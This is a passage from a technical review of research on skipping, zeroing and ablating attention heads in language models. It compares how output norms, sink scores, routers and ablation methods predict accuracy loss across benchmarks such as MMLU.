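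To avoid computing heads only to discard them, the system gives each remaining layer a router, a single-layer network that scores every head from the current stream. Shrestha and colleagues trained the routers on 400,000 tokens from WikiText-2, using the heads with the highest norms as the correct answers. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 heads per layer and a stream of 4,096 coordinates, a router needs about 131,000 multiplications per token, compared with 67 million for the layer's four attention matrices. The system still computes queries, keys and values for all heads, so no keys or values are missing when later tokens need them. For heads the router doesn't select, it skips only comparing the query with the stored keys and averaging the values.

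### Which tasks lose accuracy first

Shrestha and colleagues evaluated the routers on nine tasks. In the Llama models, the routers skipped only attention heads, so those results are the most relevant. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the routers kept half the heads in the two Llama 2 models and 62.5% in Llama-3.1-70B. ARC-Easy is the easier counterpart to ARC-Challenge.

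| Task | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | −7.6 | −7.5 | +3.2 |
| MMLU | −6.2 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| ARC-Easy | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| HellaSwag | −0.4 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.2 | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| PIQA | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| WinoGrande | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| COPA | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Average** | **−1.4** | **−1.4** | **−1.2** |

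Shrestha and colleagues describe the average accuracy as within 1% of the full model, but in all three Llama models it fell by slightly more. In the Llama 2 models, nearly all of the loss was on RTE and MMLU. Llama-2-7B's MMLU score fell 6.2 points from the full model's 41.8%, which removed over a third of its advantage over guessing (25%). With five solved examples in the prompt, the score fell 7.7 points and was the lowest of the five sparse methods they compared on that test.

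The MMLU result is much more reliable than the RTE result. On MMLU, 6.2 points is about 870 questions, far more than chance could explain. On RTE, 7.6 points is only 21 questions, and Llama-3.1-70B answered nine more questions correctly with fewer heads. Still, a loss of 21 questions in both Llama 2 models is unlikely to be only noise.

The OPT models' smaller losses on MMLU don't show that removing heads is harmless, because the models barely beat guessing even with all their heads. OPT-66B scored 26.3% with all its heads and 26.4% with 30% of them.

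### Models whose heads share keys and values

Llama-3.1-70B uses grouped-query attention. Each layer has 64 heads in eight groups, and the heads in a group share one set of keys and values. Skipping one head saves little memory traffic because the rest of its group still uses those keys and values, so the routers keep or skip whole groups. Keeping 62.5% of the heads means keeping five of the eight groups.

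Selecting heads in groups is cruder than selecting them individually. Suppose one group has one head with an output of length 3 and seven with outputs of length 0.1, while another has eight heads with outputs of length 0.5. A rule that ranks groups by their average would keep the second group (0.50) over the first (0.46) and discard the longest output in the layer. Shrestha and colleagues think such losses, along with the smaller variety of keys and values, probably explain why Llama-3.1-70B lost accuracy sooner than the other models. If so, it tolerates less zeroing at least partly because heads are chosen in groups, and its individual small-output heads may be no more important than those in older models.

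### Why the shares are larger than 12%

These systems skip far more heads than the 12% that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero on average. The three pieces of work differ in several ways.

| | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Deja Vu | Polar Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads left out | 12% on average | About 50% | 37.5% to 70% |
| Choice made for | Each input | Each token | Each token |
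| Rule | Threshold on a score | Predictor trained on a norm threshold | Fixed number per layer, chosen by a router |
| Size of models (parameters) | 0.5 to 14 billion | 66 billion and above | 6.7 to 70 billion |
| Loss accepted | 1% on MMLU | About 1 point on any task | About 1 point on average over nine tasks |

The difference in accepted loss matters. Llama-2-7B lost 6.2 points on MMLU when computing half its heads, several times the loss Sandoval-Segura and colleagues allowed. Llama-3.1-70B lost 2.1 points even when computing 62.5% of its heads. Neither result would meet the stricter standard. Deja Vu's evaluation doesn't include MMLU, so the share of heads it can skip, reported as 50%, might also shrink under that standard. We don't yet know how many heads a system could skip per token while losing no more than 1% on MMLU.

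Choosing heads for each token should raise the share of heads that can be skipped. Suppose a head's output has length 0.1 at 80 positions and length 4 at the other 20. Its average is 0.88, close to the layer's mean of 1, so a rule that makes one choice per head for the whole input will keep it everywhere. A rule that decides at each token can skip it at the 80 positions where its output is small.

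Khaki, Li and colleagues (2025) give some support for this in *SparseLoRA*, a method for faster fine-tuning. They found that a head could spread its attention evenly for one token and attend sharply for another. When they removed 90% of the query and key computation for whole batches of text, accuracy on maths problems was 79.6% if they removed whole heads and 80.7% if they removed individual coordinates. But they didn't compare choosing per token with choosing per input, and none of the papers on the other systems made that comparison with everything else held constant.

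Model size has been tested directly, at least within the OPT family, where the larger model tolerated losing 70% of its heads much better than the smaller one. The pattern is weaker in Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter model lost less on MMLU than the 7-billion one, but their average scores fell equally. Nobody has separated the effect of a model's age from the effects of its training data or design.

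Keeping a fixed number of heads per layer probably doesn't help. If four heads all have outputs of length 1, keeping the top two removes half the layer's output, while a threshold of 0.4 removes nothing. A fixed number guarantees the system reaches its target share on every token, but forces it to skip heads whose outputs aren't small. Shrestha and colleagues suggest letting the number vary by layer and input, but leave that to later work.

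### Testing the norm apart from the predictor

Deja Vu's two-pass test and the Polar Sparsity perplexity test measured norms by running every head, so they evaluate the norm itself as a way of ranking heads. The accuracy tables instead evaluate a trained network's predictions about the norm.

If a model still does well when a predictor makes some mistakes, choosing heads by their true norms would probably have worked at least as well. A loss is harder to interpret. Llama-2-7B may have lost accuracy on MMLU because heads with small outputs mattered, or because the routers misjudged which outputs would be small. Shrestha and colleagues trained the routers on encyclopaedia articles, which look quite different from MMLU prompts. Repeating the test with measured norms would remove the routers' mistakes and help to distinguish the two explanations.

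Khaki and colleagues compared estimated with true activations for fine-tuning. The model scored 81.1% on maths problems with activations estimated from a compressed copy of its weights, and 81.4% with the true activations. They also tested the norm against random choice, which the head-skipping experiments on OPT and Llama did not. When they removed 90% of the coordinates in the value and output matrices, choosing by norm gave 81.4% and choosing at random gave 79.6%. So the norm is informative, although even random choice did fairly well. These figures are for single coordinates during fine-tuning, and the gap could be larger or smaller for whole heads in a finished model.

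Choosing heads by output norm beats choosing them at random, but other criteria may work better. *ShadowLLM* (2024) trained a predictor on other measures of importance and reported over 15% better accuracy than earlier methods on OPT and Llama 2 models. It also changed the predictor itself and covered MLP neurons as well as heads, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from ranking heads differently.

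### Newer systems that don't use the norm

*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) sorts heads by their ability to find repeated text. It places the same short passage at the beginning and end of a long document and measures how much attention each head sends from the later copy back to the earlier one. The highest-scoring heads form a retrieval set, and the rest form a local set. The paper describes this behaviour as so stable that one long text is enough to sort the heads. This need not conflict with Deja Vu, where the choice of heads had to follow the context, because a head can always be capable of finding repeated text and still have a small output when the context contains none.

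*Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) builds head selection into the model. Each token activates a fixed number of heads, and the others compute no query, key or value for it. In the paper's example, token 8 uses heads 0 and 3, and token 9 uses heads 2 and 3. Token 9 can attend to token 8 through head 3 but not through head 2, which computed no key or value for token 8. Deja Vu had to repair such gaps because OPT was trained with every head's keys and values, whereas this model is designed to have them. Skipped heads can't be ranked by output norm because they produce no output.

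## Experiments that remove or study particular heads

Zeroing many heads at once measures how many a model can do without, but it doesn't explain why some small-output heads can be removed and others can't. Some researchers have removed heads one at a time, or in small sets chosen for a particular behaviour. Most of them recorded attention weights rather than output norms, so their results only indirectly test the assumption that small-output heads contribute little.

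### A head that is dormant on prose and active on code

Guo and colleagues looked for heads in Llama-2-7B whose behaviour changed with the kind of text. Their clearest example is head 25 of layer 16 (counting both from zero), which gave most of its attention to the sink on passages from Wikipedia but not on code from GitHub. They then set the head's value vectors to zero, which makes its output zero, and measured how much the loss rose. They describe the increase as significant on code and minimal on Wikipedia.

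In the same layer, Head 28 was more dormant on code than on Wikipedia. Head 20 was dormant on some inputs and active on others, but Guo and colleagues saw no difference between the two sources.

A norm measured on one kind of text therefore can't justify deleting a head permanently. A deletion list based on Wikipedia would probably include head 25 and keep head 28, and a list based on code would do the reverse. A mixed sample may not solve the problem. If a head's average output norm is 0.1 on prose and 2 on code, and the sample is 95% prose and 5% code, the overall average is only 0.195 and the head still looks idle. Averaging the norm separately for each kind of text and taking the highest average would catch this head, but only if the sample included code.

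Guo and colleagues identified dormant heads by their attention patterns and value drains, but didn't report output norms for these three heads. Head 25 probably had a small output norm on Wikipedia text, because value drains shrink a head's output.

### How training can produce a dormant head

The same researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on artificial text, where they could see why the head went dormant. The text uses 64 distinct characters. After most characters, the next one depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. The exceptions are the three trigger characters "t", "e" and the space. After a trigger, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "h" followed by "e" leads to another "h". The MLP can learn the ordinary rule from the current character alone, but only the head can read the earlier character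 that the trigger rule requires.

The trained head attended to the sink at ordinary characters and to the preceding character at triggers. Zeroing the head made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but left predictions after ordinary characters unchanged.

Guo and colleagues explain the dormancy with a simplified model in which the head adds directly to the scores of the 64 characters. At an ordinary character, the MLP already gives the right probabilities, so the head can only make them worse. Training reduces this interference by moving attention to the sink and shrinking the sink's value vector. That would explain why heads with small outputs can often be removed with little harm. In OLMo-7B, a full-sized language model, attention to sink tokens in layer 24 also rose early in training and their value vectors shrank, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't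 prove it.

The simplified model also shows that a harmless output doesn't have to be short. Let $w$ be the attention weight on the sink, $\beta$ the sink's value vector, and $r$ the weighted sum of the other characters' value vectors. The head output is $w\beta + r$. Guo and colleagues prove that the loss at ordinary characters reaches its minimum when

$$\beta = c\,\mathbf{1} - \frac{r}{w}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $c$ can be any number. Substituting this into the head output gives $wc\,\mathbf{1}$, which raises all 64 scores by the same amount. The softmax ignores such a shift, so zeroing the output changes nothing. Its length is $8wc$, which is 14.4 if $w$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 2.

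Training doesn't usually produce such a long vector. When attention to the sink is already very high, gradient descent from a random start shrinks the sink's value vector to about an eighth of its initial length. In a deeper model, the head's output would also pass through later layers, which might respond to it.

### Removing heads that attend to a sink

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* tests heads one at a time and finds that only those with a high sink score, meaning high attention to the first token, can consistently be zeroed with little loss of MMLU accuracy. Zeroing low-scoring heads has more varied effects, and in some cases clearly lowers accuracy.

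The drops were largest in Gemma-3-4B. The paper attributes this to the model's small number of heads, 272 compared with 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-4B, which leaves less redundancy per head. That is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways.

The sink score was less reliable in early layers. Some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B had high sink scores, yet zeroing their heads sometimes lowered accuracy. In the other two models, early heads had low scores, but zeroing them had little effect. This agrees with evidence that a first token's value vector can carry useful information near the start of a model.

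The paper also removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that scored highest and leaving the first and last layers intact. The table shows the results before and after removal. The average covers eight multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU.

| Model | Pruning ratio | MMLU | Average | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 59.7 → 59.4 | 64.8 → 64.1 | 10.21 → 11.27 |
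| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 70.1 → 69.0 | 64.9 → 64.3 | 17.31 → 19.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 74.1 → 71.1 | 71.6 → 69.4 | 10.18 → 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 65.3 → 52.4 | 67.3 → 63.1 | 7.71 → 20.55 |

Removing 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads lowered its MMLU score by nearly 13 points, although removing its high-scoring heads one at a time had seemed almost harmless. The small effects may have added up, or the 25% may have included lower-scoring heads that weren't harmless to remove even alone. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

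The paper concludes that attention patterns are a better basis for pruning than magnitudes, but it compared them only with the magnitudes of weights and of weights combined with activations. It didn't rank heads by output norm, so the conclusion doesn't extend to that measure.

### Similar sink scores with opposite effects

A study of models that process video, audio and text together found no such pattern. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni and tested it on AVHBench, which checks whether sound leads a model to report things that aren't in the video, and whether the video leads it to report sounds that aren't there. The table shows six of the heads. A positive number means that removing the head raised accuracy.

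| Head | Sink score | Change on errors caused by sound | Change on errors caused by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +0.88 | +0.48 |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.87 |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.62 | +0.09 |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.43 | −0.48 |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.55 | −0.13 |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.75 | −1.32 | −0.44 |

The first and last heads have almost the same sink score, but removing one helped and removing the other hurt. The head with the highest score in the table was among the most damaging to remove.

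Yoo and colleagues infer that the sink's value vectors carry useful information. Their results also fit the simpler explanation that the model needs what these heads draw from the other tokens. They found that the sink's keys and values were short, but did not measure the lengths of the head outputs. Their results show that sink score alone is an unsafe basis for removing heads from this model, but leave open whether output norm would be a better one.

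The six heads are also examples, and their results have no error margins. In a search through every head in a model, some gains and losses will occur by chance, so the largest changes probably overstate the true effects.

In another experiment, they made sink heads more active by zeroing the largest coordinate of the sink tokens' key vectors, which almost eliminated attention to those tokens. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on AVUT and from 54.1% to 48.6% on DailyOmni, two benchmarks of questions about video and sound. In a second model, video-SALMONN2+, accuracy on DailyOmni fell from 51.7% to 37.8%.

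Removing a sink differs from zeroing the heads that use it, because without the sink, heads that had added little begin adding larger vectors. A model's performance can therefore depend on a head's output staying small, yet not drop when that output is set to zero. Yoo and colleagues didn't compare the two interventions on the same heads, so their result doesn't show how much zeroing would have hurt performance.

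### Output norm and damage measured on the same heads

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, measured output norms and zeroed heads to find the parts of a model that help it process stories. They used 13,530 short passages, which other language models had rated from 1 to 5 for narrativity (how story-like each was).

They measured each head's output norm before the output projection and averaged it over each passage. They then calculated the rank correlation between that average and narrativity, and selected the heads with a correlation of at least 0.5, whose outputs tended to be larger on more story-like text.

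If output norm reflects how much a head matters, zeroing the selected heads should raise the loss more on story-like passages. Liu, Joshi and colleagues tested this on 394 separate passages rated by people. They zeroed all the selected heads together and correlated the rise in loss with narrativity. The table compares the results with those for random heads and for MLP neurons selected by the same method using their activations.

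| Model | Selected heads | Correlation for selected heads | For random heads | For selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2 of 144 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 of 208 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 of 1,024 | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.65 |

Output norm and the damage from zeroing agreed only weakly. Each selected head's norm had a correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity, but the damage from zeroing the heads had a correlation with narrativity of at most 0.27. The latter correlation was absent in GPT-2 Small, and weak but statistically distinguishable from zero in the other two models.

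The difference in set size weakens the comparison with neurons as evidence against the norm. The neuron sets contained between 2,534 and 4,157 neurons, and zeroing that many can give a clearer signal than zeroing two or three heads. Other heads may also have compensated for the zeroed ones.

This experiment tests whether a given set of heads matters more on texts where its outputs are larger. Ranking heads for removal requires comparing different heads on the same text. Liu, Joshi and colleagues recorded the norms needed for that comparison, but they zeroed heads only in sets because testing each one individually would have taken too much computation. A direct test would be to zero each head alone and plot the rise in loss against that head's output norm, ideally on several kinds of text.

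Their benchmark results also show that a norm pattern can be a poor predictor of which tasks need a head. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they zeroed the 28 selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets of 28.

| Task | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of a story, in English | −2.1 | −0.6 |
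| Choosing the ending of a story, in Russian | −4.0 | −1.2 |
| CosmosQA (questions about personal blog stories) | −4.0 | −6.2 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions, with a relevant fact supplied) | −1.5 | −2.8 |

The selected heads mattered more than random ones for choosing endings, as expected from their norms. But on CosmosQA, which also uses stories, removing the selected heads did less harm than removing random ones.

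Zeroing only 2.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads at random lowered its CosmosQA score by 6.2 points, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 17% of the same model's heads, chosen by relative output norm, and stay within 1% on MMLU. The benchmarks differ, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of choosing by norm. But the random result shows that zeroing even a small fraction of this model's heads can hurt its performance on some tasks.

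### The direction of a head's output

To first order, the effect of removing a contribution depends on its direction as well as its length. Yoo and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the direction. At every position except the sink, they turned head outputs towards the sink's value vector and rescaled them to their original length. For example, an output of (3, 4) has length 5. If the sink's value vector points along the first coordinate, doubling that coordinate gives (6, 4), and rescaling to length 5 gives about (4.2, 2.8).

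Accuracy rose on all three parts of AVHBench, from 80.1% to 80.8%, from 75.4% to 75.7% and from 59.9% to 60.5%. These gains are small and reported without error margins. Still, the intervention changed the model's answers while preserving the length of every output it rotated, so measuring the norm at that point would not reveal the change.

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) based a head's score on the direction of its output. They studied questions whose answers a model can't find by matching words. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a long text and add a vector that raises the logit of "Yuki", the name of a character whom the text connects with the tower.

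For each token $j$ in the text, they calculate how much the head's use of that token raises the score of the correct answer:

$$\phi_j = a_j\,(v_j W)\cdot u$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector, $W$ the head's slice of the output projection, and $u$ the vector that the model's final matrix uses to score the correct answer. The paper sums $\phi_j$ over the relevant passage and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. In the paper's illustration, one head has an attention weight of 0.30 on the relevant token but a $\phi$ near zero, because the vector it adds is at a right angle to $u$. Another head has a weight of only 0.08 and a $\phi$ of 1.3.

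The researchers then disabled the heads with the highest scores. They replaced each head's query with a fixed average, which stops its attention from adapting to the question but doesn't set its output to zero. On NoLiMa, a benchmark of such questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Disabling 5 heads reduced this to 0.321, and disabling 50 reduced it to zero. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an earlier method, which gives high scores to heads that attend to tokens the model then copies, reduced it only to 0.292.

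To isolate the effect of direction, Gema and colleagues repeated the selection using attention weights alone. Disabling the 50 heads chosen this way left scores of 0.148 in Qwen3-8B and 0.346 in Qwen3-32B, compared with zero and 0.077 when the selection included direction. The two methods did about equally well in two other models. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the 20 heads chosen by attention alone did more damage. Including direction made the selection more reliable across models, though not better in every one. Gema and colleagues didn't test a ranking by output norm.

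They also disabled the heads with the most negative scores. These heads also raise the score of the correct answer, but mostly through tokens outside the relevant passage. Their contributions to the answer were as large as those of the top heads, yet disabling up to 50 of them left performance near the baseline.

This seems to show that a model can do without some large contributions, but the method of removal may explain part of the result. If a head attends to much the same tokens whatever the question, giving it an average query hardly changes its output. Zeroing the head would delete that output and could do more harm.

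### Heads that look inactive on one task

Gema and colleagues identified 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, about 4% of its attention heads. They disabled these heads and tested the model on MuSiQue and BABILong, which they hadn't used to select the heads. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong questions require following an object through a series of movements. They also tested simple sums and knowledge that doesn't depend on a supplied text, such as which country Paris belongs to.

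| Task | All heads | 50 retrieval heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| BABILong | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Factual recall and arithmetic | Baseline | Near baseline |

Testing only factual recall and arithmetic would have made these 50 heads look inactive, but deleting them would have ruined the model's ability to answer questions about a long document. Disabling 50 random heads changed the scores on MuSiQue and BABILong by no more than 0.05, so a general sensitivity to losing heads can't explain the damage.

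The pattern was less consistent in other models. Across six models and these two benchmarks, disabling the top 50 heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in 8 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs.

For similar reasons, MMLU results can't establish that a head is inactive. The questions mostly draw on knowledge stored in the model, so a head that finds facts in long documents might have little effect on them. If such a head's output is small on MMLU and large on MuSiQue, choosing which heads to zero separately for each input would keep it when it matters. But Gema and colleagues didn't report how output norms changed between tasks, so this remains untested.

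The sink-aware pruning results also depend on the benchmark. Removing heads from Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 25% lowered the MMLU score by 12.9 points, but PIQA by only 1.3 and ARC-Easy by 1.2. Perplexity and MMLU can even rank two methods in opposite orders. A competing method based on weights and activations had better perplexity than sink-aware pruning (10.75 against 20.55) but a much worse MMLU score (34.4% against 52.4%).

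Testing heads one at a time can also miss important heads, because a head can seem dispensable alone and still belong to a group that the model needs. Gema and colleagues ranked heads both by their own score and by activation patching, which changes a head's activation and measures the effect on the answer. The two top-10 lists shared only 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore describe their 50 heads as collectively important, without claiming that the model depends on each one.

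### Large outputs at only a few positions

Even on the right task, an average over positions can hide a head's activity. Suppose its output has length $b$ at a fraction $f$ of the positions and a smaller length $s$ at the rest. The average is $s + f(b-s)$. If the mean for the layer is $m$ and the threshold for relative output norm is $\tau$, the rule zeroes the head whenever

$$f < \frac{\tau m - s}{b - s}$$

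The table shows how this works for a 3,000-token prompt with a threshold of 0.4, a layer mean of 1 and a length of 0.1 at the quiet positions.

| Length at the active positions | Largest share of positions that the average hides | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.8% | 473 |
| 5 | 6.1% | 183 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 45 |

The rule could therefore zero a head at 183 positions where its output is five times the layer's mean.

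In Guo and colleagues' artificial task, a head was active after trigger characters and dormant elsewhere, which shows that heads can divide their behaviour in this way. However, they didn't report the head's average output norm, which may have been fairly large because the triggers were the three most common characters. The task therefore doesn't show that a small average can hide an important head, though this remains possible in language models.

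Retrieval heads would be a sensible place to look for heads that matter despite a small average output norm. Gema and colleagues scored heads only at the steps where the model produced a correct answer token, after contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A head that retrieves information only at those steps would have a small average norm over the whole text. Measuring the norm at the last position would detect a head that becomes active as the answer begins, but would miss one that gathers information at an earlier token for later layers to use.

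The root-mean-square norm gives more weight to rare large outputs than the mean norm does. A head whose output has norm 5 at 6% of positions and 0.1 elsewhere has a mean norm of 0.39, just below the threshold in the example, but a root-mean-square norm of 1.23. None of the twelve scores that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested used the root-mean-square norm or the largest norm at any position.

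## Experiments that compare zeroing with other ways of removing a head

A running model needs some value in place of a removed head's output. Zero is the usual choice, but the head may never produce zero itself, so some of the drop in performance may come from the unusual replacement rather than from losing the head. The result also depends on how later layers process the change and on which other heads are missing.

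### Four replacements for a head's output

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used, and only this harm shows how much the model needs the head. Spoofing adds misleading information, so that later layers treat the input like a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

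Each of the following methods deletes everything the output says about the current input, so they differ only in how much spoofing they add.

| Method | What replaces the head's output |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a dataset |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on another input, chosen at random |
| Optimal ablation | The constant vector that does the least damage |

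Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a head's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the intact model. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. On average, zeroing, mean ablation and resampling can't do less damage than the best constant, because zero and the mean are themselves constants, and resampling uses many constants, whose average loss can't be lower than the lowest loss among them.

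The tests used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". Each test ablated one attention head or MLP block. For comparison, some tests replaced the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This counterfactual ablation changes little except the names, so it should cause little spoofing, but it requires a matching sentence for every input.

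| Method | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of zero as the replacement value, not from the loss of information. Zeroing also ranked the components quite differently than counterfactual ablation did. These figures come from one narrow task in one small model. Li and Janson don't break them down by output norm, so the share could be very different for heads with small outputs.

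A harmless zeroing is more informative than a harmful one. If zeroing a head on every input barely changes the model's predictions, replacing its output with the best constant can't change them more on average, but when zeroing changes them a lot, a different constant might still have been harmless. The guarantee about the best constant doesn't fully cover the experiment by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, because they measured accuracy and zeroed a head on only some inputs.

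### When zero and the mean give different results

Let $\mu$ be a head's mean output over a dataset and $W$ its slice of the output projection. Zero ablation adds nothing to the attention block's output, while mean ablation adds $\mu W$. The two interventions therefore differ by a vector whose length satisfies

$$\|\mu W\| \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}\|\mu\| \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\|z\|$$

where $z$ is the head output and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $W$. The second step holds because an average of vectors can't be longer than their average length. For a head whose outputs are always small, the choice between zero and the mean should therefore rarely matter.

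For other heads, the squared length of the output splits into a constant part and a varying part:

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|z-\mu\|^2$$

Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Resampling changes the output by twice the varying part because the old and new outputs vary independently. The table shows three made-up heads, each producing two outputs equally often. The last three columns give the root mean square distance between the original output and its replacement.

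| Head | Outputs | Average norm | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and nearly constant | (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) | 10.01 | 10.01 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Large and varying | (5, 0) and (−5, 0) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 7.07 |
| Always small | (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The nearly constant head has by far the largest norm, but its output carries very little information about the input. Later layers trained with that vector always present, so removing it could badly disrupt them. Replacing the output with the constant (10, 0) changes it by only 0.5, and an engineer could then delete the head and store the constant as a bias (a fixed vector that the block always adds). Some of the sink heads that Fesser and colleagues found in vision transformers are of this kind.

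A large norm therefore doesn't mean that the mean is a better replacement than zero. The varying head's mean is exactly zero, so mean ablation and zeroing are identical for this head, and both delete the difference between (5, 0) and (−5, 0). The head never outputs its mean, so mean ablation can cause spoofing too.

Zero can be a better replacement than the mean when a head's output is small on some inputs and large on others. Suppose a head outputs (0.1, 0) on half of a dataset and (5, 0) on the rest, so its mean output is (2.55, 0). On an input where the output is small, zeroing changes it by 0.1 and mean ablation changes it by 2.45. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose heads because their outputs were small on the current input, so zero was a sensible replacement. If the same head were removed on every input, the mean would be closer to its actual output on average.

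### Pruning by how much an output varies

An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, built a pruning method on the difference between constant and varying outputs. Their method, FLAP, permanently removes heads and MLP neurons without retraining the model. For each coordinate $j$ that enters a block's last matrix (the output projection, in an attention block), it computes

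$$S_j = \text{Var}(x_j)\,\|W_j\|^2$$

where $x_j$ is the coordinate's value and $W_j$ is the part of the matrix that multiplies it. This is the average squared error from replacing one coordinate with its mean. A coordinate that is always 10 scores zero, however large its weights. The score treats each coordinate separately, so it misses errors that reinforce or cancel one another when several coordinates go at once.

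FLAP standardises the scores within each layer and each type of block, removes the lowest-scoring heads and neurons, and adds their mean contribution back as a bias. It estimates the means and variances from 1,024 text samples. Pruning a 7-billion-parameter model takes three to five minutes on one GPU.

An and colleagues also compared this score with one based on the size of the activations and weights. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 after they removed half of LLaMA-7B. The intact model had a perplexity of 12.62. Every pruned model includes the bias.

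| Score | Same share removed from every layer and block type | Shares set by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Size of activations and weights | 84.79 | 34.09 |
| Variance only | 55.41 | 33.33 |
| Variance and weights (FLAP) | 57.57 | 31.80 |

Ranking by variation helped a lot when every layer had to lose the same share, but only slightly when the scores determined how much each layer lost. The bias may matter more than the ranking. Wanda-sp, a competing method that uses the same size-based score but adds no bias, had a perplexity of 366.43 with half the model removed. If its other settings match those of the first entry in the table, restoring the means alone reduced perplexity from 366 to 85. An and colleagues also compared FLAP with and without the bias, and found that the bias helped more as they pruned more.

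These results concern coordinates and neurons as well as heads, so they don't directly test head output norm. They also favour variance by design, since variance measures what is still lost after a bias restores the mean. Without that bias, the constant part of the output is lost too, so a size-based score is better justified.

At a lower pruning ratio of 20%, Wanda-sp had much worse perplexity than FLAP on LLaMA-7B but slightly higher accuracy. Wanda-sp raised perplexity from 12.62 to 22.12, but its average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks was 63.35%, compared with 63.25% for the intact model. FLAP's perplexity was 14.62 and its accuracy was 62.08%.

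### Later layers can make up for a missing head

Accuracy may also stay high because later components compensate. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, where "backup" heads took over when the usual heads were missing. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour after removing whole layers and called it the Hydra effect. One cause they identified is that some MLP layers partly erase what earlier components add, and erase less when those components add less.

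Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary training text. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and LLaMA families, with up to 7 billion parameters. They began with a head's direct effect, which is the amount its contribution adds to the correct next token's logit without passing through any later block. They then replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text and measured how much the logit changed. Self-repair is the difference between that change and the change in the direct effect:

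$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3, or 60% of the head's contribution.

Self-repair appeared in many later-layer heads in all the models. Rushing and Nanda measured it mainly on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, to avoid counting noise. Repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still lowered the logit on average. The amount of repair varied so much between heads, and between tokens for the same head, that Rushing and Nanda don't give one overall percentage. Depending on the token, later components restored anywhere from almost nothing to more than the head had added.

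### The final normalisation and the erasing neurons

Part of the repair needs no later head or MLP. The final normalisation divides the stream by its length before the model computes its logits. If removing a head shortens the stream, the same division makes every remaining contribution larger. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the divisors before and after removal. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

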